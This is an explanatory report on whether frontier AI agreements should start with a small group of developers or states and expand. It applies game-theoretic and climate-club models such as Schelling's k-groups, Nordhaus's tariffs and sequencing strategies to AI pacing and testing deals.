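# Starting with a Small Group: Minilateral and Staged Negotiation of AI Agreements among Developers and States

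## The question, the parties and the possible starting groups

An agreement on frontier AI would be a set of shared rules for the companies that train the most capable AI models and for the governments with power over those companies. The rules might cover testing before release, the reporting of accidents, or pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. As of December 2026, no such agreement binds all the companies and states that matter. Anyone who wants one has to decide, before arguing about its content, whether to invite everyone at once or have a few parties settle terms and then take them to the rest. A small group is easier to arrange, but it may be the wrong group, which is most worrying when the parties left for later are larger or more powerful than the ones who began.

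A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest level of capability, and the United States has only a handful. NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) lists most of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) as signatories of September's White House Accord, along with the chipmaker Nvidia. China's developers include DeepSeek and Alibaba. The two countries' governments are also parties. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN scientific panel's figures that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. All other countries share the remaining tenth. They include the middle powers, which are states with real economic or diplomatic weight that do not lead in frontier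 AI, such as the UK, France, Japan, India or Canada, and the rest of the UN's 193 members, most of which will mainly use AI that others build.

An AI agreement needs both companies and states because each can do things the other cannot. A developer controls its own training runs, sees what its models do before outsiders can, and can change course within days, but it cannot inspect a rival's data centre or punish the rival for cheating. Governments can legislate, inspect, impose penalties and negotiate with other governments, but they depend on the companies for much of what they know about unreleased models. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that states have kept the decisive say over agendas, negotiation and implementation in AI diplomacy, even when companies take part. His evidence stops in mid-2025 and concerns non-binding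 commitments. A December 2026 analysis by Politico, which the Greek news site Enikos summarises in *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, argues that any British-led pact would need the consent of the technology industry as well as the United States and China, and credits the industry with the strength of a nation state. The two views are compatible because states still sign the agreements, but an agreement that developers ignored would change very little.

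### Small groups, large groups and stages

Multilateralism, in the standard definition by the political scientist John Ruggie, whom Natorski cites, means that three or more states coordinate their relations under general principles that specify proper conduct for a whole class of actions. In ordinary diplomatic use, the word also suggests that all or nearly all states can take part, as in the UN.

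A minilateral agreement is one that a few parties, thought to be enough to make a difference, negotiate outside any universal body. The Indian think tank ORF (2021) describes the typical case as informal, ad hoc and small, usually involving three or four states. A plurilateral agreement is one that some members of a larger body make, usually leaving the others free to join later. The term comes from trade law, where the standard example is the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement, which binds only the members that chose to sign it. Many writers, including the Hudson Institute, use the two words interchangeably, but the distinction is useful because a plurilateral group works in front of the other members of its parent body, who can object. At the 2012 Nuclear Security Summit in Seoul, subsets of the participating states issued fourteen joint statements, often in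 stronger language than the whole summit could accept, and some governments complained that nobody had offered them the text. A minilateral group has no parent body to answer to, so it is easier to run but more likely to cause resentment.

In a staged negotiation, a first group settles terms and only then approaches further parties, the latecomers. A minilateral deal can be an end in itself, but it begins a staged negotiation when its founders intend to widen it, as in the three-step plan of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

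### From Kahler to Naím

Patrick (2015), in *The New “New Multilateralism”*, credits the political economist Miles Kahler with coining the word "minilateralism" in 1992. Kahler was writing about the institutions that the United States promoted after 1945, including the International Monetary Fund and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the World Trade Organization. In *Multilateralism with small and large numbers* (1992), he observed that these bodies always had entry requirements, but never ones so high that weaker or poorer states could not hope to join. Within them, a few large powers did much of the real bargaining. Kahler therefore defined minilateralism as a "system of governance through great power collaboration", as quoted in Falkner (2015), *A minilateral solution for global climate change?*. According to Falkner, a small group of major economies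 traded concessions out of public view in the early GATT rounds, and their small number kept the reciprocal deals simple. This bargaining took place inside a large institution and did not replace it.

In *Minilateralism*, a 2009 essay in *Foreign Policy*, the journalist Moisés Naím called the attempt to get nearly 200 countries to agree a "fool's errand". He proposed instead to bring together the smallest number of countries needed to have the largest possible impact on a given problem, and he called that number the "magic number". For trade it was the G20, with 85% of the world economy. For climate it was the 20 top polluters, with 75% of emissions, and for nuclear proliferation it was 21 states. In a 2013 piece for the Carnegie Endowment, he added the 20 largest consumers of endangered fish stocks. Naím expected the countries left out to call this undemocratic. He answered that universal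 talks had produced no major accord on a pressing issue in over a decade, and that any country willing to follow the original group's rules could join later.

Small groups may help because they contain fewer pairs of parties, each with its own quarrels and possible side deals. Five parties make 10 pairs, while 193 make 18,528. Falkner adds that negotiators behind closed doors are less tempted to posture and have more chance to build trust. Allen and Yuen (2026) list flexibility, speed and a sense of common purpose as the attractions of small groups. But Patrick, who broadly favoured such groups, found little concrete evidence in 2015 that they delivered more than formal organisations did. He also worried that they would turn public goods, which benefit everyone, into club goods for the members.

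The magic number is also harder to find than Naím suggested. Falkner collected proposals for a climate club and found that their sizes ranged from two states to twenty, depending largely on what made a state relevant. China, the United States, the European Union, Russia and India ranked in the top ten by emissions, economic output and population, while Japan, Canada and Brazil did so on only two of the three. The number is even harder to find for AI. If 75% of the activity is enough, as it was for Naím's polluters, then the magic number for AI by computing power is one, because the United States alone meets the threshold. Hardly anyone would accept that. A quarter of emissions left outside a climate deal is still only a quarter of emissions, but a developer or state outside an AI deal might use the others' restraint to catch up with them, so its present share is a poor measure of the danger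 it poses.

Falkner also distinguishes two kinds of club that tend to be lumped together as "minilateral". A club of the relevant consists of the states whose support an effective agreement needs. A coalition of the willing deliberately leaves out reluctant states, even when they hold an effective veto, and hopes that the benefits of membership will attract others. Naím's argument covers the club of the relevant, where the strong settle terms and the weak join later. It offers much less support for a coalition of the willing that must eventually take its terms to a stronger party.

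### Joining, waiting and staying out

To illustrate the remaining terms, suppose five developers do nearly all frontier training, and three of them agree to put every new model through ninety days of outside testing before release.

The fourth developer releases its models at once, takes customers from the three, and still benefits from the public confidence that their caution creates. It is a free rider, a party that benefits from others' restraint without accepting any itself. The fifth is a hold-out, a party that delays joining to get better terms. It is willing to sign but waits, hoping the three will cut the period to thirty days to win its signature. Free riders and hold-outs can look the same from the outside for a long time. This makes it hard to decide whether to offer concessions, which may bring in a hold-out but may only reward a free rider.

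A party's outside option is what it gets if it does not sign. The US government has a good one because three quarters of the largest machines' computing power is on its territory, while a small state that buys its AI abroad has a poor one. A first group can change everyone else's outside options. If the three developers slow down, the two outside the group gain ground, and staying out becomes more attractive. If large customers then refuse to buy untested models, staying out becomes less attractive.

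Depth is how far an agreement makes its parties depart from what they would have done anyway, so the same agreement can be deeper for one party than for another. The ninety-day rule is deep for a company that ships a model as soon as training ends, but shallow for one whose testing already takes three months. Real pledges often require almost no change. NEPM notes, for example, that the companies were already taking, or had already promised, some of the steps in the White House Accord.

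A conditional commitment is a promise that binds only if named others, or enough others, make it too. An example is "We will wait ninety days if the other four do," which protects whoever makes it from being the only one to slow down. A minimum participation clause provides the same protection in a treaty by delaying its entry into force until a set number or share of parties has joined. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, needed 55 ratifications, including developed countries that together accounted for at least 55% of the developed world's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990.

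Accession means joining an agreement whose terms others have already written. Patrick gives the example of the Proliferation Security Initiative, which the United States launched with a handful of partners in 2003 to intercept shipments of weapons of mass destruction. Other countries could join if they endorsed the founders' norms and priorities. This benefited the founders by making the mandate more likely to survive enlargement. But a latecomer may refuse to join because of this condition, and a powerful one can stay out without serious harm to itself.

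### The possible starting groups

Five candidates for the first group recur in the debate, and by December 2026 somebody is trying each of them.

The first group could be the strongest states, the United States and China, which agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). It could be like-minded states, which already want roughly the same thing from AI policy. Canada's AI minister convened ministers from such states on 18 September, according to a government statement (The St Kitts Nevis Observer, *Great Britain*, 2026). It could be the middle powers. *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (Chatham House, 2026) describes a joint call by 20 countries and the EU, led by Norway and Finland, for control of frontier models. It could be the companies, several of which have just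 signed the ten Dumfries House Principles (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). Or it could be everyone at once, as in July, when the UN brought all 193 member states to Geneva for its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

These groups overlap. The signatories of the joint call include Australia and Canada but also Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, so middle powers need not be like-minded about much beyond the issue at hand. The UK, also a middle power, did not sign. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, is pursuing a Manchester Compact on AI safety, which he hopes to conclude at the G20 summit in November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. A senior figure familiar with the British discussions, quoted by Enikos from Politico, compares the approach to a coalition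 of the willing. Yet the G20 includes both the United States and China, so the plan combines features of several of the five starting groups.

### Four yardsticks

An agreement's reach is how many of the parties that matter it covers. The number of signatories is not an adequate measure of this. Naím pointed out that by 2009, 184 countries had ratified the Kyoto Protocol, but the United States, then the world's second-largest polluter, had not. The second measure, depth, is how much the agreement requires of the parties it covers.

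Speed is the time from first talks to changed behaviour, and it has to be judged against AI's unusually fast progress. According to the UN panel's report, as summarised by Tanner and colleagues, the capacity of AI agents on software tasks doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, rules that take a year to negotiate would apply to agents with about three to eight times the capacity of those on the market when talks began. Durability is whether the parties still comply after a government changes, a rival pulls ahead, or the outside option improves. For example, Canada withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol in 2011, when it was far from meeting its target.

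A starting group can easily do well on one measure by doing badly on another. A few companies can sign general principles within weeks if the principles require little of them, and a universal body can include nearly every state but then spend years agreeing on the wording. A group that scores poorly at first may still be the right choice if parties that join later correct its weaknesses, so an assessment should cover the whole sequence as well as the opening deal.

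There are four kinds of evidence on such sequences, and none is enough alone. Formal models show what follows from stated assumptions about the parties' interests. Laboratory experiments show how real people behave under controlled rules, usually for small stakes. Treaty statistics reveal patterns across many negotiations, but the effect of a format is hard to separate from the reasons for choosing it. Historical cases show the bargaining in detail, but not what a different order would have produced.

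## Formal models of how large the first group must be

If a group starts without everyone, its members must rely for a while on what they can achieve alone, so they need to benefit even if nobody follows them. The economist Thomas Schelling worked out how few parties can do so in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973). In his model, identical parties each either restrain themselves or carry on as before. Each party does better by carrying on, whatever the rest do, but everybody gains when somebody else shows restraint. Schelling wrote k for the smallest number of parties that, if they restrain themselves and nobody else does, end up better off than if none had. Later writers call such a set a k-group. Its members may resent the free riders, who do even better, but they still gain from the agreement.

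How k depends on the number of outsiders varies greatly between problems. Whaling captains who want a lighthouse need only enough subscribers to keep each one's share of the cost small, and free riders who steer by the light don't make it less useful to those who paid. With a limit on whale catches, if enough vessels hunt freely, the others cannot gain by holding back, however many of them do so. Schelling also describes a harbour that clogs when more than 40 vessels use it. If there are 100 owners, 90 of them can agree to operate a third of the time, which puts 30 of their vessels in the harbour alongside the 10 outsiders. With 120 owners, the scheme works only if all of them join.

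AI agreements could be of either kind. An agreement among three companies to pool the cost of research on testing methods resembles the lighthouse example, while an agreement to slow their training runs is closer to the whaling example.

### Ten developers

Suppose there are ten developers. Each developer that restrains itself loses 1 and reduces risk by an amount worth 0.3 to every developer, itself included. If m developers restrain themselves, each of them gets 0.3m − 1 and each of the others gets 0.3m.

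| Developers showing restraint | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 3 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 2.0 | – |

Three members lose, since each pays 1 for a benefit of 0.9. Four members gain, since each now receives 1.2. So k is four.

The usual test of whether a group of four would last comes from the economics of cartels. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, and Carraro and Siniscalco (1993) were among those who applied it to treaties, which no outside authority can enforce. An agreement is internally stable if no member gains by leaving and externally stable if no outsider gains by joining. The group of four meets both conditions. A fifth developer that joined would give up 1 to gain an extra 0.3, and its payoff would fall from 1.2 to 0.5, so it stays out. If a member left, the remaining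 three would each lose 0.1 by continuing, so they would stop too. Members stay because leaving would end the agreement and reduce their own payoff from 0.2 to zero.

A group of five fails the test. Any member can leave, watch the other four carry on, and collect 1.2 instead of 0.5.

Restraint by all ten would be worth 20 in total, but the stable group delivers only 8, most of which goes to the outsiders. With a hundred developers and the same costs and benefits, the stable group would still have four members and would deliver only 4% of the possible gain. Barrett reached the same general conclusion from two different models, finding that self-enforcing agreements can do little when many countries share the resource. A more valuable agreement does not attract a larger group either. If each developer's restraint were worth only 0.15 to each of the others, seven would be needed and seven would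 stay. If it were worth 0.6, two would be enough, and the other eight would stay out.

The example makes restraint all or nothing, but in *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015), countries choose how far to cut their emissions, and the stable groups shrink to two or three. As members join, the group's best policy becomes more demanding because it accounts for harm to more countries, and each member has more to save by leaving. Ten identical countries would end up in five pairs, with a carbon price one-fifth of the efficient level. Countries of different sizes would pair by size, the largest with the second largest. Nordhaus suggests the 2014 climate agreement between the United States and China might be an example.

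Two separate groups may achieve more restraint than one larger group. Once four of the ten developers have committed, the other six could form a second group of four, whose members would each gain a further 0.2. Eight developers would then be holding back. But if the first group had recruited seven, the other three would be too few to gain from their own deal, and only seven would hold back. Schelling pointed out that a coalition can be too large because it leaves the others with no reason to organise. An American group of developers and a separate Chinese one might therefore achieve more than a single group of most of the Americans and a few of the Chinese.

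All of this depends on what the other members do when one leaves. In *Cooperation, Stability and Self-enforcement*, Chander and Tulkens (2005) compare the leave-or-join test with a notion of stability based on what whole coalitions can achieve, and are sceptical of Barrett's account of what makes an agreement self-enforcing. If nine developers would abandon all restraint when a tenth left, the full group of ten would hold, because leaving would cut the leaver's payoff from 2 to 0. But the threat is hard to believe, because the nine could each still get 1.7 without the deserter and would have to give that up to punish it. Nordhaus compares such punishments to a doomsday device, and they look least plausible when the deserter is small.

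### When outsiders speed up, or pay for staying out

Suppose now that when a group slows down, each outsider speeds up to take the group's customers, rather than carrying on as before. Each outsider that speeds up earns 0.2, but the added risk costs every developer, itself included, 0.15. In a group of four, each member now loses 0.7, because six outsiders are racing. In a group of five, each member loses 0.25. The smallest group that gains has six members, who get 0.2 each, and it passes the stability test for the same reason that the group of four did. The total number of developers now matters too, as it did for the whalers. With twenty developers, nine would have to join.

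One strong outsider can be a bigger obstacle than several weak ones. Nine members with a passive tenth developer outside would get 1.7 each. If that developer instead sprinted and reduced each member's payoff by more than 1.7, the nine would lose by holding back, and no group without it could start. It would have a reason to join, since otherwise nobody slows down and it gets nothing either, but it could demand large concessions for its signature. The others could still draft the terms without it and add a minimum participation clause that requires its signature. The number k is how many parties have to act together, which may be far more than are needed to write the text.

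In the original example, where outsiders are passive, joining always lowers a developer's payoff by a net 0.7, so any fixed penalty above 0.7 for staying out brings everyone in. More realistically, the penalty depends on how many members impose it. If each member's refusal to deal with outsiders lowers an outsider's payoff by 0.12, four members can impose a penalty of only 0.48, and their group stays at four. Seven members can impose a penalty of 0.84, so an eighth developer joins. This raises the penalty on the remaining two, and they join as well. In this case, it can be worth waiting to assemble a first group well above the minimum.

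### Penalties and privileges in climate clubs

Nordhaus tested penalties in a model of 15 regions with real data on output, emissions and trade. Members of his climate club adopt a minimum carbon price and charge the same tariff on all imports from non-members. He tried four carbon prices, from $12.50 to $100 a ton, with tariffs from zero to 10%, and looked for memberships that no set of countries would want to change.

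In Nordhaus's model, no region joined at any carbon price without a tariff on non-members. Nordhaus also started the model from the countries that had taken on binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol, with no penalties on anyone else, and the group collapsed every time. At $12.50 or $25 a ton, a tariff of 2% or more was enough for full participation. Joining a $25 club of rich countries would cost the United States a net $8.2 billion a year without a tariff, but with a 4% tariff, joining would leave it $44.1 billion better off than staying out. At $50, the club needed a tariff of about 5% to get at least 90% of the possible benefit. At $100, even a 10% tariff did not produce full participation. Over a range of intermediate tariffs, the world's average carbon price was lower with a target of $100 than with one of $50, because so few countries joined.

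This happens because a deeper agreement costs more to join, while the tariff hurts no more than before. To join, a country has to raise the price it would charge on its own from $2.50 to $25 in one case, and from $10 to $100 in the other. A plan that begins with a demanding deal and relies on pressure to widen it therefore needs more pressure as the demands grow, and a club that starts small can exert little.

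Nordhaus also makes a large assumption in the club's favour, that a change in trade law forbids retaliation. His small tariffs even benefit the countries that impose them, by improving their terms of trade, so members have their own reason to penalise non-members. A latecomer as big as the United States or China would surely respond with its own tariff, which would change the results. He also leaves open whether the club would begin with a grand conference or with a few countries that invite the rest.

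*The Club Approach* (2017), by the political scientists Jon Hovi, Detlef Sprinz, Håkon Sælen and Arild Underdal, simulates a climate club with a few founders. Each of 141 actors, counting the European Union as one, decides whether to be a member, and members spend 1% of their income on cutting emissions. Enthusiastic actors start the club and leave only if it makes them worse off than having no club at all. Reluctant actors join only if joining makes them better off. If every actor made the cuts, the benefits would be worth three times the cost.

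The founders can attract other countries by offering a club good, a benefit only for members. In this model the club good is preferential trade, which becomes more valuable as the members' combined economy grows. The founders can also make conditional commitments, which are promises to cut emissions more if a particular country joins. The table shows the share of world emissions that the club eventually covers, first without conditional commitments and then with them. The "small" trade benefit is roughly what economists expected from a trade deal between the EU and the United States, and the "medium" one is twice that.

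| Founders | No trade benefit | Small trade benefit | Medium trade benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 76% |
| United States | 0% / 0% | 41% / 47% | 47% / 77% |
| European Union | 0% / 0% | 36% / 50% | 61% / 79% |
| United States and EU | 0% / 50% | 50% / 56% | 61% / 79% |
| The 30 most vulnerable countries | 0% / 30% | 30% / 44% | 30% / 80% |

Who the founders are matters more than how many there are. When there is a trade benefit, the United States alone does better than thirty vulnerable countries in three cases out of four, because access to its market is valuable. The thirty can win over China, which emits 27% of the world's greenhouse gases, but without conditional commitments their group grows no further. China is a poor founder but is easy to recruit, because it suffers enough from its own emissions that a modest inducement is enough to make it join. A large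 latecomer therefore need not be an obstacle if it was already close to wanting the policy.

The inducements also work much better together than apart. A bigger club offers a bigger market, which draws in another member, and promises of deeper cuts attract countries that the market alone would not. With the medium trade benefit and conditional commitments, every set of founders that Hovi and colleagues tried grew into a club covering at least 76% of emissions. But they assume that everyone believes the promises, that members comply, and that polluting industry does not move to countries outside the club. When they added the effect of past military disputes, deals between the major emitters became harder to make.

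*The effectiveness of climate clubs under Donald Trump* (2017), a follow-up by the same team, examines what happens when a powerful party stays away. Its simulations compared the United States as a founder, as a follower that joins when joining benefits it, and as an outsider that never joins. Most of the loss in emissions coverage came from losing the United States as a founder. Changing it from follower to outsider reduced average coverage by only 5 percentage points in clubs without conditional commitments and by 12 in clubs with them. Another country occasionally took its place, as when India joined because China and the EU could offer it the commitments they would otherwise have offered the United States. But clubs without the United States rarely covered more than half of world emissions.

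Paying countries to join worked better still. In these simulations, the EU alone could assemble 51 actors with 63% of emissions for $66 billion, whether the United States was a follower or an outsider. Sprinz and colleagues concede that it would be hard to win voters' support for such payments. All these simulations take the founders as given, and other models address whom the founders should approach next.

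### Does a larger group mean a weaker deal?

Much of the case for starting small rests on a supposed trade-off between breadth and depth, in which an agreement that includes more parties can require less of each.

Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, traces the idea that broader agreements are shallower to models in which every member must adopt the same policy. If eleven states set a single pollution limit by majority vote, they choose the limit that the sixth-strictest state prefers. If only the five strictest states vote, they choose the limit that the third-strictest prefers, so the rule is stricter simply because the laxer states are left out.

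Gilligan then lets each state accept a different limit. One state proposes a treaty that names the members and sets a policy for each, and the invited states accept or refuse. In his numerical example, four states would each pollute at a level of 1 without a treaty, and a fifth would pollute at 2. A treaty among all five cuts total pollution from 6 to 2.18. A treaty among only the four cleaner states cuts it to 3.47, because the fifth still pollutes at 2 and the four together pollute at 1.47, compared with 0.84 under the five-state treaty. When the fifth state cuts back, the others gain, so the proposer can ask more of them in return.

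The drawback is that the deal is unequal. The dirtiest state cuts its pollution by only a third, while three of the others cut theirs by nearly nine-tenths. Similarly, an AI developer or government with a large lead might accept a slight slowdown but expect a severe one from its weaker rivals. Those rivals might prefer this to an agreement without the leader, but they would find it difficult to defend at home.

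Gilligan argues convincingly against the claim that broader agreements must be shallower. His argument is much less helpful on how to get the fifth state to sign. In his example, that state would be better off if the other four made a treaty without it, and it signs only because, under the rules, one refusal blocks the treaty for everyone. He acknowledges this as a limitation. The rule assumes away free riding, which kept the group of ten developers down to four.

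Setting different obligations for different parties has other drawbacks. Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, point out that a uniform treaty wastes incentives on states that would have complied for less, but tailoring terms to each state multiplies the work of negotiation. Nordhaus makes the sharper objection that separate terms are unstable. Suppose three countries can share a surplus of 300 and any two of them can make a deal. If they agree on 100 each, two of them can then propose 110, 110 and 80. The country left with 80 can tempt one of the others away with a better offer, and so on without end. He blames this instability for part of Kyoto's trouble, since its members had separate targets, and he prefers a single carbon price for everyone.

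The choice depends partly on how much the rule can vary between developers. A limit on the growth of computing power can vary easily, but a ban on releasing models that help people make biological weapons can vary little, if at all, so the old trade-off may return there. Whether the trade-off appears in actual treaties has to be tested statistically.

### Models of the AI race

Few formal models of AI competition include anything like a first group that negotiates and then expands. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or pause, and calculates how damaging a race must be before pausing serves their own interest. The model has only two players, so there are no other states that could join later.

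*To regulate or not* (2019) allows any number of teams. In each round they share a market in proportion to their speed. Safe teams pay for precautions, while unsafe teams work faster but may be found out, in which case nobody uses their products. The teams decide separately, so the model has no coalition, but its formulas show the incentives a coalition would have to overcome. With ten teams, a market worth 10 per round, precautions that cost 0.1, and unsafe teams that work twice as fast, each team earns 0.9 if all are safe. A team that switches to being unsafe earns 1.82 if it isn't found out, so it would have to be found out slightly more than half the time to make switching unprofitable. Leaving detection aside, being unsafe earns a team 0.65 more than being safe when only three other teams are safe, and 0.92 more when the other nine are. As in Schelling's whaling problem, the last recruits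 are the most expensive. These figures cover only market earnings and leave out the harm from an accident.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) models cooperation between pairs of developers. If two developers make a deal, their combined value rises by a fixed proportion and they split the increase equally. With a 20% gain, developers worth 10 and 6 would each gain 1.6, less the cost of finding each other. Outsiders cannot free ride because only the pair benefits. This seems to describe shared research fairly well but shared restraint poorly.

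The same model helps explain why developers race. A disaster harms the leader and the followers equally, so it does not change the advantage of being first over being second. The point at which a developer worried about losing the lead launches therefore does not depend on the size of the disaster. An agreement between two developers would not by itself change this for a third.

Even without a model that has all the right parts, some of the climate results should apply to AI. One is the leave-or-join test, which assumes only that parties compare what they would get inside and outside the group. Another is the finding that members must be able to offer or withhold something valuable. The small number of frontier developers also helps, because Barrett's pessimism was about resources that many parties share. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* describes a model of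 climate talks whose results similarly supported negotiating with only the twenty or so largest emitters.

Other assumptions look much weaker. Climate models can treat outsiders' reaction as a correction, because most estimates that Hovi and colleagues cite put it between 5% and 30% of the emissions members save. In a race for a technological lead, the reaction could cancel the whole benefit. The version of the ten-developer example that applies to AI is therefore probably the one in which outsiders speed up, and there the first group has to be larger or include the strongest party.

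The inducements to join would change too. Hovi and colleagues describe clubs that snowball because a trade area becomes more attractive as it grows, but they note that the advantage from a new technology shrinks for each country as more countries share it. A club that mainly offered access to advanced chips or models might draw its first few recruits easily and then stall. It would have almost nothing to offer a country that already makes its own.

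Climate models also usually assume that harm rises steadily with emissions, so that half the effort brings half the benefit. Some AI risks may be closer to a threshold, where one reckless developer is enough to cause a catastrophe. If only restraint by all ten developers removed the danger, restraint by nine would achieve nothing, but the tenth would have every reason to join once the others had. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites work by Katzke and Futerman and by Young that describes the AI race as already having roughly this structure. They call it a trust dilemma, in which restraint is the best choice for each side provided that the other side also holds back. A first group would then need a way for each party to check that the others had really slowed down, rather than tariffs or subsidies to win over the rest. Climate models offer little guidance on such checks because they mostly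 assume compliance.

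## Formal models of whom to approach first

Whoever starts a negotiation has to choose whom to approach first. James Sebenius, a negotiation scholar at Harvard Business School, examined this choice in a 1996 essay, *Sequencing to Build Coalitions*, which drew on a 1991 chapter he wrote with David Lax.

Their method, backward mapping, begins with the final agreement the initiator wants and the parties it must include. The initiator identifies the party that will be hardest to win and asks whose prior consent would do most to sway it. The initiator then asks who could sway that second party, and works backwards until reaching one that would agree today. The Program on Negotiation's *How to Avoid Intercultural Barriers* (2009), adapted from a column by Sebenius, compares this to project management, where a planner fixes the endpoint and works back to the present. It also explains why the common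 advice to start with one's allies is unreliable. When the United States built its coalition against Iraq in 1990, it left out Israel, a close ally, because Israeli membership would have made it harder for Arab states to join.

Backward mapping is also useful when the hardest party refuses to talk. The Program on Negotiation's *Have you chosen the right counterpart?* reports that Lax and Sebenius advise negotiators in this position to ask whether they are dealing with the right person. But the method only works if the initiator knows how one party's consent will affect another, and an early deal can make a reluctant party either more or less willing to join.

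### Two cases with three parties

Suppose that A wants an agreement with B, which is willing, and with C, which is powerful and reluctant.

In the first case, A and B agree to allow into their markets only AI models that have passed their safety tests. C would lose 1 by joining, because its companies would have to take the tests too. If A approaches C first, C refuses, because it would get 0 with no agreement. But once A and B are allied, C would lose 3 in sales by staying out, so it joins. A should therefore settle with B first, much as American and British regulators agreed on bank capital rules before the wider Basel accord of 1988.

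Since C would lose 3 by staying out and only 1 by joining, A could demand further concessions worth almost 2 and C would still join. But C can anticipate this, and the more A plans to extract, the more C would pay B to turn A down. It would pay up to 1 if it expected to lose 1, and nearly 3 if it expected to lose nearly 3. A powerful C will have many ways to break up the first deal. The plan works best if A and B can finish their deal before C reacts, or if B gains too much from the alliance for C to buy it off.

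In the second case, A and B agree to slow down their training runs. C gets 0 if there is no deal and 2 if all three slow down. If A and B slow down without C, C gets 3, because it benefits from the lower risk and gains ground on both of them. If A settles with B first, C stays out, since joining would reduce its payoff from 3 to 2. A has therefore lost C by starting with B, the easier party, even though C would have preferred a three-way deal to none.

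In both cases, B is willing and C is reluctant. The right order depends on whether the deal between A and B hurts or helps C, and an initiator can't tell that just by ranking the parties from easiest to hardest.

### Conditional commitments

In the second case, A and B can still win C over if each promises to slow down only if the other two do. C can then no longer get 3 by staying out. It gets 2 if it joins and 0 if it refuses, since neither of the others slows down without it. C therefore joins, provided it believes that A and B would abandon their two-party deal.

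C may have good reason to doubt that A and B would carry out their threat to walk away if it refuses. Suppose A and B would each gain 1 from slowing down without C, and 2 from slowing down with it. If C refuses, each of them would lose 1 by walking away, so they'll be tempted to slow down anyway. Suppose also that C gains 2 from joining, 3 from staying out while the others slow down, and nothing if they walk away. If C thinks they would walk away with probability p, refusing is worth 3(1 − p) to it on average, so it joins if p is more than one third. The threat has to be more convincing when C gains more from staying out while the others slow down. If that were worth 6 to C, p would have to be more than two thirds.

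Now suppose that A and B would each lose 1 by slowing down without C, because C would race ahead and take their customers. If C refused to join, they would abandon the deal out of self-interest, and C knows it. So a conditional commitment is most credible when the first group is too small to gain by itself. If the group could gain without C, it needs some way to commit itself to abandoning the deal if C refuses. A minimum participation clause helps, but A and B could sign a second treaty without the clause the next day. The clause therefore deters C from staying out mainly to the extent that a second treaty would be slow or embarrassing to arrange.

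A and B could also offer C a reward for joining, as the founders did in the simulations by Hovi and colleagues. They could promise extra restraint worth more than 1 to C, which would make joining worth more than 3. A and B would not have to threaten to give up a deal they liked, but C would have to trust them to keep their promise after it signed.

A penalty of more than 1 for staying out would also work, if C believed it would be imposed. Trade is an obvious source of penalties, but according to Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, linking trade to a public good creates, at best, a coordination game, in which each party wants to join if enough others do and to stay out if they don't. Full cooperation is then possible, but so is no cooperation at all, and theory can't reliably predict which will happen.

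### One leader and two followers

Aghion, Antràs and Helpman (2007), in *Negotiating free trade*, study a leading country that can bargain with two others one at a time or both at once. The leader makes take-it-or-leave-it offers and can compensate the others with payments or with concessions on unrelated matters. Their main assumption is that a deal among all three produces more in total than any other arrangement. They also assume at first that the talks end as soon as anyone refuses, although a deal already made between two countries stays in force.

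Suppose a deal among three countries, A, B and C, is worth 12 in total. If there is no deal, each country gets 2. If only two make a deal, they get 6 between them. When A, the leader, bargains with B and C together, either can end the talks, so A must offer each of them the 2 it would get without a deal, and A keeps 8. If A bargains with them in sequence, it still has to offer the first country only 2, but the second now compares A's offer with what it would get by staying out while the other two make a deal.

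| What a country gets if the other two make a deal without it | A's best order | A keeps | A keeps if all bargain together |
|---|---|---|---|
| B gets 2, C gets 0.5 | B, then C | 9.5 | 8 |
| B gets 5, C gets 5 | all together | 8 | 8 |
| B gets 1, C gets 5 | C, then B | 9 | 8 |

The first row is like the case of the safety tests. In the second, both followers gain from others' restraint. In the third, C would gain from being left out and B would lose, so A signs C first, before there is a deal that C could benefit from as an outsider. B then joins for 1. In general, Aghion and colleagues find that the leader prefers to bargain in sequence if at least one follower would lose from being left out, and with everyone together if both would gain. If it bargains in sequence, the last country it approaches is the one that would lose the most, or gain the least, from others' agreement.

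Under these assumptions, all three countries eventually sign, whatever the order. The order affects only how they share the gains, and any extra profit the leader makes by negotiating in sequence comes out of the last country's share. Aghion and colleagues observe that if being left out hurts, identical countries that don't know which of them will lead would prefer a rule requiring everyone to bargain together. They also point out that a leader has an incentive to worsen the last country's position outside the agreement before approaching it. Small states therefore have reason to distrust exclusive groups, even those that eventually let them in.

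The result in the third row depends on C believing that its refusal would end the talks. If A could turn to B instead, C would expect A and B to reach a deal worth 5 to C, so it would demand at least 5 to join. A would then keep only 6 by approaching them one at a time, less than the 8 it could get by bargaining with both together. With other numbers, A would settle for a partial deal. Aghion and colleagues show that, with this change to the rules, a partial deal can result only if one follower gains from being left out and the other loses.

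Talks among all three rely on the same assumption. A can offer C as little as 2 because the rules contain a conditional commitment that nobody gets a deal if C refuses. Aghion and colleagues note that A would get the same payoff from either format if it could bargain in sequence after joint talks failed. Inviting everyone at once makes the second case easier only if the parties have also agreed not to continue without C.

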